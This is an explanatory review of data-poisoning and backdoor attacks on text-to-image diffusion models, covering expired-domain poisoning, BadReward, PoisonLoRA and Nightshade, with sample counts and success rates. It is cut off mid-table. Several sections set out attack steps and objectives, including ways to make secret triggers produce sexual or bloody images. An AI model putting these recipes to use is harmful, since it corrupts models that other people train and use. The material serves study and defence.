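# Data poisoning of text-to-image diffusion models, and why harmful images remain hard to prevent

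## How these models learn from captioned images, and what poisoning is

A text-to-image diffusion model is a neural network that turns a written description, called a prompt, into a picture. It starts from random noise and removes the noise step by step, using the prompt to guide each step. Stable Diffusion, whose weights anyone can download, is a well-known example. Developers train these models on hundreds of millions of captioned images, mostly gathered from the web, and nobody checks the pairs one by one. Someone can therefore change what the finished model draws by adding images and captions to that data, which is called data poisoning. The result may be a nuisance, such as cats when the user asked for dogs, or a violent or sexual image in response to an innocent prompt.

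### From a captioned image to a trained network

The usual design comes from *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, by Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021). At the time, training the strongest models that ran diffusion on raw pixels took the equivalent of 150 to 1,000 days on a single graphics processor. To reduce this computation, Rombach and colleagues first trained an autoencoder, a pair of networks called the encoder and the decoder. The encoder compresses an image into a much smaller grid of numbers, the latent, and the decoder rebuilds the image from it. The diffusion model then works only on latents. The *Qwen-Image-2.0 Technical Report* (2026) describes a model whose encoder shrinks each side of the image sixteenfold, so a 1,024-by-1,024-pixel image becomes a 64-by-64 grid.

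Training repeats one exercise many times. The training program draws an image and its caption, encodes the image, picks a random time step and mixes in a matching amount of noise. At an early time step the latent is almost intact; at the last one, practically only noise remains. The network receives the noisy latent, the time step and the caption, and it has to output the noise that went in. The loss, the quantity that training tries to make small, is the average squared error of that guess:

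L = E[ ‖ε − ε_θ(z_t, t, τ(y))‖² ]

- E is the expected value, an average over random draws of the image x with its caption y, the noise and the time step.
- ε is the noise that the program added, a grid of random numbers from a standard normal distribution.
- t is the time step, which fixes how much noise there is.
- z_t is the noisy latent. If z is the clean latent of x, then z_t = α_t z + σ_t ε, where the two coefficients set the proportions of image and noise at step t.
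- τ is the text encoder, a network that turns the caption y into a list of vectors, one for each token (a word or a piece of a word).
- ε_θ is the denoiser, the network that guesses the noise, and θ stands for its adjustable weights.
- ‖·‖² is the sum of the squared differences between the true noise and the guess.

After each batch of examples, the program shifts the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. To make a new image from a user's prompt, the model starts with pure noise. The denoiser predicts the noise, and a sampling rule removes part of what it predicted. These two steps repeat, and then the decoder turns the last latent into pixels.

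The formula has no term for whether y describes x. The caption is just an input that helps the network guess the noise. If captions containing "dog" regularly accompany pictures of cats, the loss is lowest for a network that draws cats when prompted with "dog". An ideal learner would reproduce the proportions in its data, so if a tenth of the images captioned "dog" showed cats, about a tenth of the images it generated for "dog" would show cats. Real networks depart from this, sometimes by a lot, but it is a useful baseline for interpreting attack results.

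### How words attach to parts of the picture

In the original design, the caption reaches the denoiser through layers called cross-attention. At each position in the latent grid, the layer computes a query vector from the image features there. From each token of the caption it computes a key vector and a value vector. The match between queries and keys gives the attention map

M = softmax(QKᵀ / √d),

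where Q and K collect the queries and keys, d is their length, and the softmax turns each row into positive weights that sum to one. The entry M_ij is the weight of token j at position i. Each position then receives a mixture of the value vectors in those proportions. Roughly, the map settles where a word acts and the value settles what it contributes there, a division that *A Survey of Multimodal-Guided Image Editing with Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2024) also draws.

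Researchers can inspect and change these attention maps. Hertz, Mokady and colleagues (2022), in *Prompt-to-Prompt Image Editing with Cross Attention Control*, plotted them for a picture of a bear and a bird, and found that the weight at the bear's pixels fell on the word "bear". When they changed "lemon cake" in a prompt to another kind of cake but kept the old attention maps, the picture kept its layout. Without the old maps, the new prompt gave an unrelated composition, even with the same starting noise. Scaling the weights of the word "fluffy" up or down made a ball more or less fluffy. Tang, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *What the DAAM*, built similar word-to-pixel maps for Stable Diffusion and tested how well they outlined the objects that nouns name.

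Suppose a photograph of a cat has a caption about a dog. The positions that cover the cat have no better word to draw on than "dog", so training reduces the error by changing the weights so that "dog" matches cat-like features and contributes cat-like content. One such pair has very little effect among thousands of correctly captioned ones, but enough of them change what the word means to the model. The change is visible in the model's attention maps. When Shan, Ding and colleagues poisoned the word "hat" with bananas in *Nightshade* (2023), the attention map for "hat" afterwards picked out a banana.

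Poisoning can alter only the parts of a model that the developers train. Rombach and colleagues trained the text encoder together with the denoiser. Developers of more recent models often use an already trained language model as the encoder and freeze it, as in *SeFi-Image* (2026) and the *Ovis-Image Technical Report* (2025). Poisoned captions then change how the denoiser uses the vector for "dog" but not the vector itself, so inspecting the text encoder alone would not reveal the poisoning.

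Many newer models also drop the separate cross-attention layers. Qwen-Image-2.0 puts text tokens and image latents in a single sequence and runs one transformer, the type of network behind language models, over both. Attention still mixes words with image positions, and some evidence suggests that poisoning still works on this design. In *Silent Branding Attack*, Jang, Choi and colleagues (2025) poisoned training sets with company logos. With the same kind of poisoned data, the logo appeared in 45% of images from SDXL, a later version of Stable Diffusion, and 24% of images from FLUX, a transformer-based model. They caution that this gap does not necessarily mean FLUX is more resistant, since the two models also differ in resolution.

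### The stages of training

The first and longest stage is pretraining on web data. Hugging Face's *Stable Diffusion v1-1 Model Card* lists 237,000 training steps on an English-language web collection, then 194,000 at higher resolution on 170 million larger images. Web captions usually come from alt text, the description that a web page attaches to an image, which *Lens* (2026) describes as often short, underspecified and sometimes incorrect. Some developers now use a model to write new captions, and *SeFi-Image*'s corpus contains 450 million images captioned this way. Replacing captions can correct false labels, but it doesn't remove manipulations in the images themselves.

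Next, the developer continues training the existing model on new data. According to Hugging Face's *Stable Diffusion* page, version 1.3 was made by training version 1.2 for another 195,000 steps, with the caption left out for a tenth of the examples to support classifier-free guidance, a way of strengthening the prompt's influence during generation. Continued training on a small, specific dataset is called fine-tuning. A developer may use it to improve the whole model with hand-picked images, and a hobbyist may use a few pictures to teach a downloaded model one person's face or one artist's style.

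In preference tuning, usually the last stage of training, the model learns from judgements of finished images. *SPROUT* (2026) describes a loop in which the model generates several images for each chosen prompt, a second network called a reward model scores them, and those scores guide the model's update. Ovis-Image was instead trained on pairs of images, with one image in each pair marked as preferred.

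Qwen-Image-2.0 trained for 700,000 steps in pretraining, 250,000 in continued training and 10,000 in fine-tuning, with a learning rate (the size of each weight change) that ended at a tenth of its starting value. A poison sample in pretraining is diluted by the whole web corpus, but in a hobbyist's folder of a few dozen images it makes up a noticeable share of what the model sees at that stage.

### Kinds of poisoning

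*Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025), a report from the US standards institute NIST, defines common terms for attacks on AI systems and classifies the attacks by the stage at which they occur and by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. For generative AI, it lists poisoning alongside evasion, privacy attacks and misuse. An attack on an image model is easier to understand if we ask what the attacker wants, what cue triggers the effect and what the attacker has access to.

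An attacker may want the model to draw the wrong image for a chosen word, to produce a harmful image, or to become unable to draw much of anything. The first two goals are targeted poisoning. Some attacks fall between these goals, such as the one by Jang and colleagues, which makes a model add logos to its images. An advertisement on a backpack is unwanted but hardly dangerous, although they point out that an attacker could use a hate symbol instead.

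The cue is whatever in the prompt brings out the effect. It may be an ordinary word that any user might type, or a secret trigger. Hidden behaviour that appears only with a secret trigger is called a backdoor. There may also be no cue. Jang and colleagues fine-tuned SDXL on images that all contained the same toy, in different places and styles, with captions that never mentioned it. The toy then appeared in every image they generated from plain prompts. During training, the network had to predict the noise over the toy whatever the caption said, so it learned to produce the toy regardless of the prompt.

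Without a cue, an attacker needs many more poisoned images. When a quarter of the training images carried the logo, it appeared in 10.5% of the generated images, and even with the logo in every training image, the figure reached only 45%. When Jang and colleagues tied the logo to a common phrase about image quality, poisoning 5% of the images was enough to reach 45.5%. The likely reason is that every clean image in the set dilutes the poison when there is no cue, whereas a cue limits the dilution mainly to clean images whose captions contain the same words, and there may be few of those. These experiments also assume that the user downloads a ready-made dataset from the attacker. Poisoning a quarter of the 800 million images behind *Lens* would take 200 million pictures, which no outsider is going to supply.

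An attacker who has access only to the data can leave pairs of images and captions where a developer may collect them, and the developer then trains with the ordinary loss. An attacker who controls the training run can also change the loss, the noising process or the text encoder, then publish the finished model for others to download. *Attacks and Defenses for Generative Diffusion Models* (Truong, Dang and Le, 2024) describes backdoor attacks as changes to both the data and the training objective. One early example, TrojDiff, requires control of training because it alters the noising process for a target image, so that the image gradually becomes a noisy version of a trigger picture instead of plain noise. When the trained model starts from that noisy trigger, it generates the target image.

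Whether a reader can compare the sample counts of two studies therefore depends on the attacker's access. If the attacker controls only the data, each poison sample carries about the same weight as a clean one, and the count measures how much poison it takes to overcome the clean data at that weight. An attacker who writes the loss can give the poisoned examples ten times the weight and need fewer of them. TrojDiff targeted a single image. Another backdoor attack, which changed the training loss, needed half of the dataset, according to Shan and colleagues. Neither figure indicates how many images a stranger would have to put online. Even two data-only studies are comparable only if the reader knows the training stage and the number of clean images for the same concept (the word in the prompt together with what the model draws for it).

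### Planted harm and learned harm

A model can produce harmful images even if nobody attacks it. Shan and colleagues note that the people who assembled the early web datasets did little moderation and mostly removed pairs whose caption was missing or didn't match the picture. A violent photograph with an accurate caption passes that check, and the network learns from it as it does from any other photograph. Some developers now filter out inappropriate content before the first stage of training, as in the pipeline for Qwen-Image-2.0.

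The training loss does not distinguish between the two kinds of harm, but different prompts produce them. Learned harm appears mostly, though not only, when a prompt describes it, so a tester can look for it with a list of unsafe words. For planted harm, the attacker chooses the prompt, which may be harmless or may contain a trigger that no tester would think of. Safeguards that rely on words can therefore miss planted harm. A check on the finished image can catch either kind if it recognises the harm.

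### Measuring an attack

Attack success rate is the share of generated images that show the effect the attacker wanted, but the definition of that effect varies by study. Shan and colleagues generated 1,000 images per poisoned concept and counted those that a classifier assigned to a different concept. A deformed blob can count as a success on this test, and even clean models scored up to 8%. Success rates were generally higher when people rated the images instead. Jang and colleagues counted an image only if a detector found the particular logo in it. A rate of 45% on this stricter test may well be more impressive than a higher rate on the classifier test, so the two rates are not directly comparable.

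FID, the Fréchet Inception Distance, measures how far generated images as a group lie from real ones. *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule* (2017) introduced it. An image classifier called Inception converts every image into a vector of features, and the method summarises each group by the mean μ and the covariance Σ of its vectors (r for real, g for generated):

FID = ‖μ_r − μ_g‖² + tr(Σ_r + Σ_g − 2(Σ_r Σ_g)^½)

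Here tr is the sum of the diagonal entries of a matrix, and lower values are better. *CADMA* (2026) criticizes FID for combining realism and variety in one number, and *TRIG* (2026) recounts earlier findings that image resizing and compression shift the score. A poisoned model that fails only on the word "dog" can also score almost as well as before over a broad set of prompts. A good FID is therefore evidence against general damage but does little to rule out a targeted attack.

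CLIP is a model that maps images and texts to vectors in one space. *Tortoise and Hare Guidance* (2025) defines CLIP similarity as the cosine of the angle between an image's vector and a text's vector, so a higher value means a closer match. Researchers use it to check whether a model still follows its prompts, and developers use it to remove badly matched training pairs. This filtering works against dirty-label poison, whose captions visibly do not fit the images, but clean-label poison, whose captions appear to fit, is designed to pass the filter. CLIP similarity can also fail to reveal an attack when used to test the finished model. In the logo experiments, it averaged 0.314 after training on clean data and 0.313 after training on poisoned data.

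## Where poisoned data can enter

Each stage of training draws on a different source of data, and attackers can reach some of these sources much more easily than others. Pretraining uses images from websites that anyone can set up or buy. Preference tuning uses pairs of images that paid annotators compare, so an attacker needs a way into the annotation work. After training, users download add-ons from people they don't know, and some developers train new models on images that an existing model generated.

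### Web data

Many large image datasets are lists of web addresses with captions. LAION-5B, for example, has five billion entries. Publishers leave out the pictures themselves because storing them is expensive and republishing them can raise copyright and privacy problems. Anyone who wants to train on the list downloads every picture from its original site, sometimes years after the publisher compiled it. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, pointed out that the picture at an address can change in the meantime. They call an attack that exploits this split-view poisoning, since the publisher and the later user see different content at the same address.

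The simplest way to change the images is to buy the domain that hosts them. When a domain's owner stops paying for it, someone else can register it and serve any file at the old addresses. Carlini and colleagues checked which domains in ten datasets were for sale. In LAION-400M, a list of about 400 million images, 0.71% of the images were on expired domains. By buying the domains with the most images per dollar, an attacker could control 0.01% of the list, or about 40,000 images, for $60 a year. For $1,000, an attacker could control at least 0.05%, or about 200,000 images. New datasets are vulnerable too. COYO-700M took nearly a year to compile, and on the day it was released, an attacker could already have bought control of 0.1% of its images for $1,000.

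This matters only if people still download the images on the lists. To check, the researchers bought six expired domains from each dataset and logged the requests, answering each with an error message. They counted a download only when one internet address had requested at least 90% of the images under their control. Even by this strict definition, they recorded more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned.

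The buyer of a domain controls the pictures but not the captions, which stay fixed in the list, so the buyer has to look for domains whose captions already contain the right words. Carlini and colleagues tested this by replacing 1,000 pictures in their own copy of LAION-400M, 0.00025% of the total, and training a CLIP model on it. The attack changed the model's classification of a chosen picture in 60% of cases, and made the Stable Diffusion safety filter flag a chosen picture as unsafe in more than 90%. They did not train an image generator. Making a model misclassify one picture is probably much easier than changing what a generator draws for a common word, where clean pictures dilute the poison.

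An attacker who has run a website from the start controls the captions as well as the images. Shan and colleagues note that the attacker can put a false description in the alt text, which browsers show only when the image fails to load, so ordinary visitors would not notice it. But the attacker has to hope that a dataset publisher collects the page, whereas the buyer of an expired domain already knows which addresses are on the list.

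Publishers can prevent split-view poisoning by adding a cryptographic hash to each entry. The hash is a short fingerprint computed from the file that changes if any part of the file changes. The downloading program recomputes the hash and discards the picture if the two differ. After Carlini and colleagues reported the problem, publishers added hashes to six datasets, including LAION-400M and the three parts of LAION-5B. The researchers also added a hash-checking option to img2dataset, the download tool behind about three quarters of the requests they had logged. Three datasets released after the first version of their paper still lacked hashes.

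The check discards many harmless pictures, because websites often resize or recompress their images. Of the 3.3 million images in the 2018 dataset Conceptual Captions, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. A developer who insisted on a match would discard over 60% of the pictures still available. A perceptual hash, which tolerates small changes, would keep more of them, but an attacker can design a poisoned picture that passes it. A matching hash also shows only that a picture has stayed the same since the publisher computed the hash, so the check misses pictures that were already poisoned at that time.

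Distributing copies of the content instead of links still leaves some risk of poisoning. Wikipedia publishes regular snapshots of its articles, copying them in a predictable order. A vandal can edit an article just before it is copied, and the snapshot will include the edit even if a moderator reverts it minutes later. From past editing records, Carlini and colleagues estimated that an attacker could poison 6.5% of English articles this way, although they note that rate limits and bans would probably make the real figure lower. These snapshots are mostly used for language models, but the same weakness could affect any dataset copied from a public site on a known schedule.

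### Captions written by a model

When developers replace web captions with machine-written ones, website owners no longer control the captions. This also weakens the expired-domain attack, because the captioning model describes whichever picture is downloaded. An attacker who wants to pair a picture with the wrong caption now has to make the captioning model write that caption.

An attacker can compromise the model that writes captions for training images. *The Alignment Illusion* (Duan, Yao and colleagues, 2025) mentions earlier work that did this by poisoning the vision-language model, a network that takes in images and text and writes text. Every image generator that later trains on its captions may inherit the errors. The attacker would first have to persuade a developer to use the poisoned captioner, or poison the data someone else uses to train one.

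An attacker can also alter the pictures instead of tampering with the captioner. Sun, Hon and colleagues note in *Generate "Normal", Edit Poisoned* (2026) that changes too small for people to notice can alter a vision-language model's output. If the captioner writes "dog" under an altered photograph of a cat, the developer's own software has created a dirty-label pair without the attacker supplying a false caption. The alteration has to fool a captioner that the attacker may be unable to inspect, and survive resizing and compression. If the developer also filters the new pairs with CLIP, the same alteration has to fool CLIP too.

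### Preference data

Preference tuning became common only recently. Duan and colleagues surveyed 14 image models released since mid-2023 and found that none had reported using it before May 2025. Every model with a public technical report since August 2025 used it. Preference datasets are far smaller than pretraining datasets, so the same number of poisoned entries makes up a larger share of the data.

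The reward model r learns from annotated pairs of images by minimising

L = −E[ log σ( r(p, x_w) − r(p, x_l) ) ],

where p is the prompt, x_w is the preferred image, x_l is the rejected one, and σ is the logistic function, which turns the difference in scores into a probability. The loss falls as the preferred image's score rises above the other's. Most reward models don't look at the pixels directly. They compute the score from the features of an existing image encoder, often CLIP, whose weights are public and stay frozen.

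BadReward, the attack that Duan and colleagues designed, exploits this frozen encoder. In its more realistic version, the attacker can submit prompts and image pairs for annotation but can't choose the winner. Suppose the goal is to make a model add blood to pictures of traffic accidents. For each prompt, the attacker generates a good picture without blood, a poor picture without blood, and a picture with blood. The attacker then adjusts the good picture by solving

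minimise ‖g(x) − g(x_t)‖² subject to ‖x − x_b‖_∞ ≤ 8/255.

Here g is the frozen encoder, x_b the good picture, x_t the bloody one and x the adjusted picture. The constraint limits the change in each colour value to 8 steps on a scale of 255. The adjusted picture looks almost the same as the good one, so annotators prefer it to the poor picture, but its features are close to those of the bloody one. The reward model therefore learns to give high scores to the features of a bloody scene, and preference tuning pushes the image generator towards such scenes.

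The researchers added such pairs to a public set of about 45,000 human comparisons, so that 2% of the data was poisoned. A reward model built on CLIP then scored the bloody picture higher in 98% of test pairs, compared with 26% after training on clean data. After tuning with the poisoned reward, Stable Diffusion 3.5 included blood in 93% of its images for accident prompts, compared with 5% for the clean model. For SDXL, the share rose from 3% to 61%. Training directly on the pairs, without a reward model, produced blood in 41% of images from Stable Diffusion 3.5 and 52% from SDXL.

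On Stable Diffusion 3.5, the attack failed at one of its six goals, which was to turn cats into flat anime drawings. Such cats appeared in only 2% of images with the reward model and 16% without it. The clean model had produced none in 256 attempts. Duan and colleagues suggest that tuning with a reward can strengthen only what the generator already produces occasionally. If they are right, a model that almost never produces a certain kind of harmful image would be harder to corrupt at this stage, although they did not test this directly.

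The researchers compared BadReward with two attacks on fine-tuning data, one of them Nightshade. Counting the better of its two versions each time, BadReward beat both in 7 of 12 combinations of model and goal, so it was about as strong as poisoning the images directly. When the researchers poisoned Stable Diffusion 3.5 during fine-tuning and then did preference tuning on clean data, the poison's effect faded. BadReward has the advantage of poisoning preference tuning, the last stage, so no later training weakens it, at least until someone updates the model again.

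The poisoned pairs were hard to detect. In a blind test of 120 pairs, with three annotators for each, the annotators preferred the altered picture in 92% of pairs and flagged under 1% as suspicious. The best statistical detector found only 6.4% of the poisoned pairs at a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of clean ones. Two filters were also tested on the finished images. The Stable Diffusion safety filter blocked only 8 of 159 images with blood, while Q16 blocked 149 but rejected three quarters of all the images it checked.

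How likely such an attack is depends mostly on access. The attacker must get pairs into the annotation process and know which encoder the developer uses. Duan and colleagues assume the attacker can insert the pairs, but did not try this on a real annotation platform. They also did not test what happens when a vision-language model picks the winner instead of a person.

### Shared add-ons and models

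Many users change the images a model generates by loading a small file called a LoRA (low-rank adaptation). For each weight matrix W it modifies, the file holds two narrow matrices, A and B, and the image software replaces W with W + αBA, where α is a strength set by the user. Because A and B are narrow, the file is usually 2 to 200 megabytes. People share LoRAs on sites such as Civitai and Liblib, often after merging several into a new one.

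Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Customization under Fire*, studied what happens when such a file has a hidden function. In their attack, PoisonLoRA, the attacker copies a popular add-on, adds the hidden function and offers the copy for free. The attacker needs no access to anyone's training data, and an ordinary home graphics card is enough. They tested four scenarios:

- A common word in the prompt makes the image include a phishing link.
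- A general word such as "sports" makes a particular brand's logo appear.
- A secret trigger produces sexual images.
- A secret trigger produces bloody images.

In the phishing and brand scenarios, the victim is an ordinary user who happens to type the trigger word. In the sexual and bloody scenarios, the attacker keeps the trigger secret and could sell it to people who want to get around a platform's rules.

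For the phishing and brand attacks, the researchers generated fewer than 20 images with the original add-on and made altered versions that showed the link or logo. They then trained the copy to behave like the original on clean prompts while learning the altered images for the chosen word. For the sexual and bloody scenarios, they used no images and instead edited the add-on's cross-attention weights so that the trigger had the same effect as a forbidden word. This took about 17 seconds. In offline tests, success rates on the intended prompts ranged from 85% to 100%, depending on the scenario and the add-on.

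A hidden function of this kind might easily disappear when a user merges the file with others. To prevent this, Chen and colleagues trained the add-on to withstand small changes to its weights. At each training step, the program shifted the weights slightly in the direction that increased the loss most and computed the update from there, which made the result depend less on exact weight values. In tests on Civitai, the phishing and brand attacks still worked in all 100 images after five successive merges with clean add-ons. But in an offline merge that gave the clean add-on one and a half times the weight, the phishing rate fell to 29% for prompts without either add-on's style words, though it stayed at 75% for prompts that used the poisoned add-on's own style.

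The paper's abstract reports about 100% success on Civitai and Liblib across four scenarios, but the researchers tested only the phishing and brand attacks on those platforms because the sites' rules forbid sexual and bloody content. On Civitai, success ranged from 85% to 100% across different add-ons, with 100 images per test. The brand attack was also less discreet than the abstract suggests. With two of the five sampling methods, the logo appeared in almost a quarter of the images generated from prompts without the chosen word, which an attentive user might well notice.

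Both platforms accepted every poisoned file. Their automatic check compared file hashes to catch reposts of other people's work, but a retrained copy has a different hash. The sites also moderate preview images, but the uploader selects those. According to Chen and colleagues, neither site examined the weights. The researchers kept their uploads private and deleted them after the tests, so the results don't show whether a later scan or a user complaint would have exposed the files. Both platforms acknowledged the report but gave no detailed plans for fixing the problem.

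Scanning the weights is still too inaccurate for a busy site. The researchers tried PEFTGuard, which classifies add-ons by their weights alone. In its best result on attacks with unfamiliar targets, it caught all 50 poisoned files but also flagged 22 of 50 clean ones. Chen and colleagues cite a figure of hundreds of thousands of new LoRAs a month on Civitai, so false alarms at that rate would overwhelm any human review.

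Attackers can also share a complete model. Sun and colleagues trained an image generator to hide a very faint logo in its pictures. The user sees nothing unusual until they edit a picture with a second, trustworthy model, which may pick up the faint pattern and draw the logo clearly. The logo appeared in 32.2% of edited images on average. In a preliminary test with a car maker's logo, it appeared in 45% of images when the user asked for a car to be added and 4% when the user asked for a bag. The source is hard to trace because the logo becomes visible only after editing, so a user would probably blame the editing model.

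### Generated training data

A poisoned generator can also damage models trained on its output. In *TEMPO-Diffusion*, Aiken, Branco and colleagues (2026) consider a developer who downloads a generator to make more training images for a classifier. The attacker has trained this generator to put a small coloured square into some images of one class. Unlike TrojDiff, this attack doesn't require the attacker to supply the starting noise, which would be unrealistic once the model runs on someone else's computer. Aiken and colleagues used a small noise pattern as the trigger and trained the model to react to it only during part of the denoising process. The square then also appeared with ordinary noise, in 3% to 29% of the images of the chosen class and in almost none of the others.

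In one version of the attack, the developer requests pictures of one class and sometimes receives pictures of other classes with the square on them. The developer's program files everything under the requested label, so the classifier learns to associate the square with that label. Adding the square to a test image made the classifier give that label 69% to 99% of the time. Accuracy on clean images fell by less than five percentage points, so a routine test might not reveal the fault.

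The attack was less reliable in a clean-label version, where the square appears only on images that really belong to the requested class. Its success rate ranged from 18% to 96%, depending on the dataset and sampling method.

These generators were small models for traffic signs and simple objects, and they took a class label instead of a text prompt. Aiken and colleagues used a bright magenta square so that software could count it easily, but a person looking through the images would also notice it. They argue that an attacker could use something subtler. The experiment shows that a fault can pass from a generator to a classifier, but it does not measure how much would pass from one large text-to-image model to another.

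### Evidence from outside the laboratory

All the attacks described above are researchers' experiments, and none is a confirmed poisoning of an image model in public use. The closest to a real-world test of distribution is a small pilot by Chen and colleagues, in which harmless-looking variants of popular add-ons gained more than 100 downloads within 24 hours. The poisoned files stayed private, so the pilot shows that users will download a stranger's copy of an add-on, but not that anyone has spread poisoned files this way.

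Carlini and colleagues wrote that they knew of no real attack on a large web dataset. They searched for traces of one by looking for domains that had changed owner and begun serving different images. They found one such domain in Conceptual Captions, for which they had the original images. A speculator had bought the domain and was answering every image request with an advertisement. Anyone who downloaded the dataset after that would have received some advertisements paired with unrelated captions, although nobody seems to have intended to poison a model.

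LAION-400M was harder to check because the researchers had only the CLIP features of the original images. By August 2022, about 183 million images had changed at least slightly. The researchers inspected a sample of a few thousand domains, including the 700 with the most changed images, and found none that looked malicious. This is some evidence that nobody had carried out the expired-domain attack on a large scale by then. It is little evidence about other routes, because poison that was on a page before the publisher compiled the list, or that is in a shared add-on, would not show up as a changed image.

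## Making an ordinary word produce the wrong image

Shan and colleagues argued in their work on Nightshade that an attacker who wants to change what a model draws for one word competes mainly with the clean training images for that word, which are far fewer than the images in the whole dataset. Measured against the whole dataset, poisoning would seem impractical for someone who can only put captioned pictures on the web. Research on image classifiers suggests that a backdoor takes at least 5% of the training data and general damage about 20%, and even 1% of a dataset of 600 million images would be six million pictures.

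### How few images each word has

They call this concept sparsity, and measured it in LAION-Aesthetic, a widely used set of 600 million captioned images. They treated every noun in the captions as a concept and counted how often it appeared. More than 92% of the nouns each appeared with fewer than 240,000 images, or 0.04% of the set. "Dragon" appeared with about 294,000, or 0.049%.

A model also learns about dogs from pictures captioned "puppy", so Shan and colleagues made a broader count that included related nouns. They turned each noun into a vector with CLIP's text encoder and treated two nouns as related if their vectors were less than 4.8 apart, a threshold based on the distances between known synonyms. "Dragon" rises to 0.104% of the dataset in this count, about 624,000 images. Some words increase much more, such as "portrait", which goes from 0.17% to 3.28%. But over 92% of concepts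 still have less than 0.2% of the images each.

The number of images related to a word is a better guide to how hard the word is to poison than the number of images with the exact word. In a test on 15 objects, attack success tracked the first count closely and the second only weakly.

### Mislabelled pictures

Shan and colleagues first tried a simple dirty-label attack. For each of 121 concepts (91 everyday objects and 30 art styles), they paired captions about the concept with images of an unrelated one, such as captions about dogs with pictures of cats. They then added these pairs to the training data of four models.

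The researchers trained a text-to-image diffusion model from scratch on a million images from Conceptual Captions, where the average concept had 2,260 related clean images. With 500 poison samples, 77% of the generated images were not classified by CLIP as the right concept, and with 1,000 samples the figure was 92%. Human raters put the failure rates at 82% and 98%. The researchers kept the model small by commercial standards because each training run took eight days on one high-end processor.

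The other three models (Stable Diffusion 2, SDXL and DeepFloyd) were already trained, so the researchers simulated a developer's update by continuing the training on 100,000 random images from LAION-5B plus the poison. Their original training had included an average of 986,000 clean images per concept, yet the attack succeeded 85% of the time with 750 poison samples and more than 90% of the time with 1,000. Art styles were easier to corrupt than objects, probably because a style fills the whole picture and an object only part of it.

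The plain attack has two practical weaknesses. Most pictures that an attacker uploads will never reach a training set, so getting the required 1,000 into the final data is difficult. A person or a CLIP filter can also easily spot a cat captioned "dog".

### How Nightshade builds a sample

Nightshade is meant to fix both problems. Suppose again that the attacker wants "dog" to produce images of cats. The attacker starts from a collection of ordinary captioned photographs and works in three steps.

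1. **Choosing the captions.** A text encoder ranks the captions by how close they are to the word "dog". The attacker keeps the 5,000 closest and draws the needed number from them at random. This favours captions that are really about dogs over captions that mention one in passing, and the random draw makes the set harder for a defender to reproduce.
2. **Making the anchors.** The attacker asks an openly available image model for plain pictures of a cat. These anchor images show a cat as such a model typically draws it.
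3. **Altering the photographs.** For each chosen caption, the attacker takes the dog photograph that belongs to it and changes the pixels slightly, so that the image encoder gives it nearly the same features as an anchor.

The third step solves

minimise over δ: ‖F(x + δ) − F(x_a)‖² + λ · max(LPIPS(x, x + δ) − p, 0)

- x is the dog photograph, δ the change to its pixels and x_a the cat anchor.
- F is the image encoder of a model to which the attacker has access.
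- LPIPS is a measure that estimates how different two pictures look to a person.
- p is the permitted visible difference, which the researchers set to 0.07.
- λ sets how heavily the program penalises a change above that limit.

The first term pulls the photograph's features towards the cat's. The second is zero while the change stays within the limit and grows once the change exceeds it. Each image took an average of 94 seconds on a single graphics card.

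This works because the denoiser learns only from latents, and developers normally keep the image encoder fixed while they train the rest of the model. A human reviewer sees a dog with a caption about a dog, so the sample looks clean-label. But the denoiser receives that caption with something close to a cat's latent, which makes the sample nearly dirty-label for training. BadReward, the attack on preference data, uses a fixed encoder in much the same way.

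### Why a few consistent samples outweigh many varied ones

Nightshade needed about 100 samples, while the plain attack needed several times as many. Shan and colleagues attribute the difference to the consistency of Nightshade's samples. Clean web images of dogs, by contrast, show different breeds, poses and backgrounds, and many of their captions are mostly about something else. Each image shifts the model's weights in a somewhat different direction, so the shifts partly cancel.

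Suppose image i shifts the model's weights by g + e_i, where g is the part shared by all images of the concept and e_i is particular to that image. After n images, the shared parts add up to n·g. If the particular parts point in unrelated directions, their sum grows only in proportion to √n and teaches the model nothing about dogs in general. In a varied set, g is a small part of each shift. Nightshade makes g a much larger part because its captions all focus on one word and its altered photographs all push the model toward typical cats.

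This can hardly be the only reason, since in the from-scratch tests one poison sample offset about 50 clean ones. The training loss is another likely reason. With a squared error, larger mistakes cause larger weight changes. A model that already draws dogs well makes fairly small mistakes on clean dog pictures and larger ones on a cat latent captioned "dog", so the poisoned pair moves the weights further. Shan and colleagues note that poison tends to have a high loss, but did not measure how much each factor contributes.

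There is better evidence that hiding the cat inside a dog photograph does not itself strengthen the attack. The researchers also made poison with Glaze, an earlier tool from their group that shifts an image's features without selecting for consistency. This poison needed 800 samples, about as many as plain mislabelling. *Understanding Implosion in Text-to-Image Generative Models* (Ding, Li and colleagues, 2024), a later paper from the same laboratory, compared altered photographs with openly mislabelled pictures that were just as typical of the destination concept, and found that the mislabelled pictures did more damage. The comparison is indirect because the paper studied attacks on many words at once, but it suggests that Nightshade's strength comes from the choice of captions and anchors, and that concealment weakens it.

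### Success, transfer and persistence

Attacks on the four models succeeded in roughly 70% to 80% of generated images with 50 Nightshade samples. The rate on SDXL was 85% with 100 samples and 91% to 96% with 200, depending on the test. Images that still passed the classifier's check were often deformed, such as a dog with six legs. Raters found only 40% of these images usable after 25 poison samples, and 20% after 50.

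The wording of the prompt made little difference. On an SDXL model with 200 samples, the success rate stayed between 89% and 91% when the prompt put the dog in a new place, showed it from behind, changed its colour or asked for a painter's style. With prompts of more than 30 words, the rate was still above 80%.

In these tests the attacker had the same image encoder as the developer. An outsider may have to guess which encoder the developer uses, so the researchers also made 200 samples with one model and used them to attack another. The success rate was still between 72% and 90%, compared with 87% to 96% when the two models matched. Samples made with SDXL transferred best. All four models date from 2023 or earlier, so the test does not show how well the samples would work on newer encoders, such as those that compress images more heavily.

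Later training on clean data weakens the effect slowly. The researchers poisoned a Stable Diffusion 2 model with 500 samples, then trained it on another 200,000 clean images, and the attack still succeeded 84% of the time. This is weaker evidence about attacks that use the usual 100 samples. The test also covered only ordinary training. In the BadReward experiments, the effect of poisoned fine-tuning data faded when Duan and colleagues applied preference tuning on clean data.

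### Spread to related words

If poisoning "dog" affected only that exact word, a user could avoid the attack by typing "puppy". Shan and colleagues therefore poisoned single concepts in SDXL and measured how often the model failed on other concepts. They grouped the other concepts by how far their word vectors were from the poisoned concept's.

| Distance from the poisoned word | Concepts in the group (average) | 100 samples | 200 samples | 300 samples |
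|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (the word itself) | 1 | 85% | 96% | 97% |
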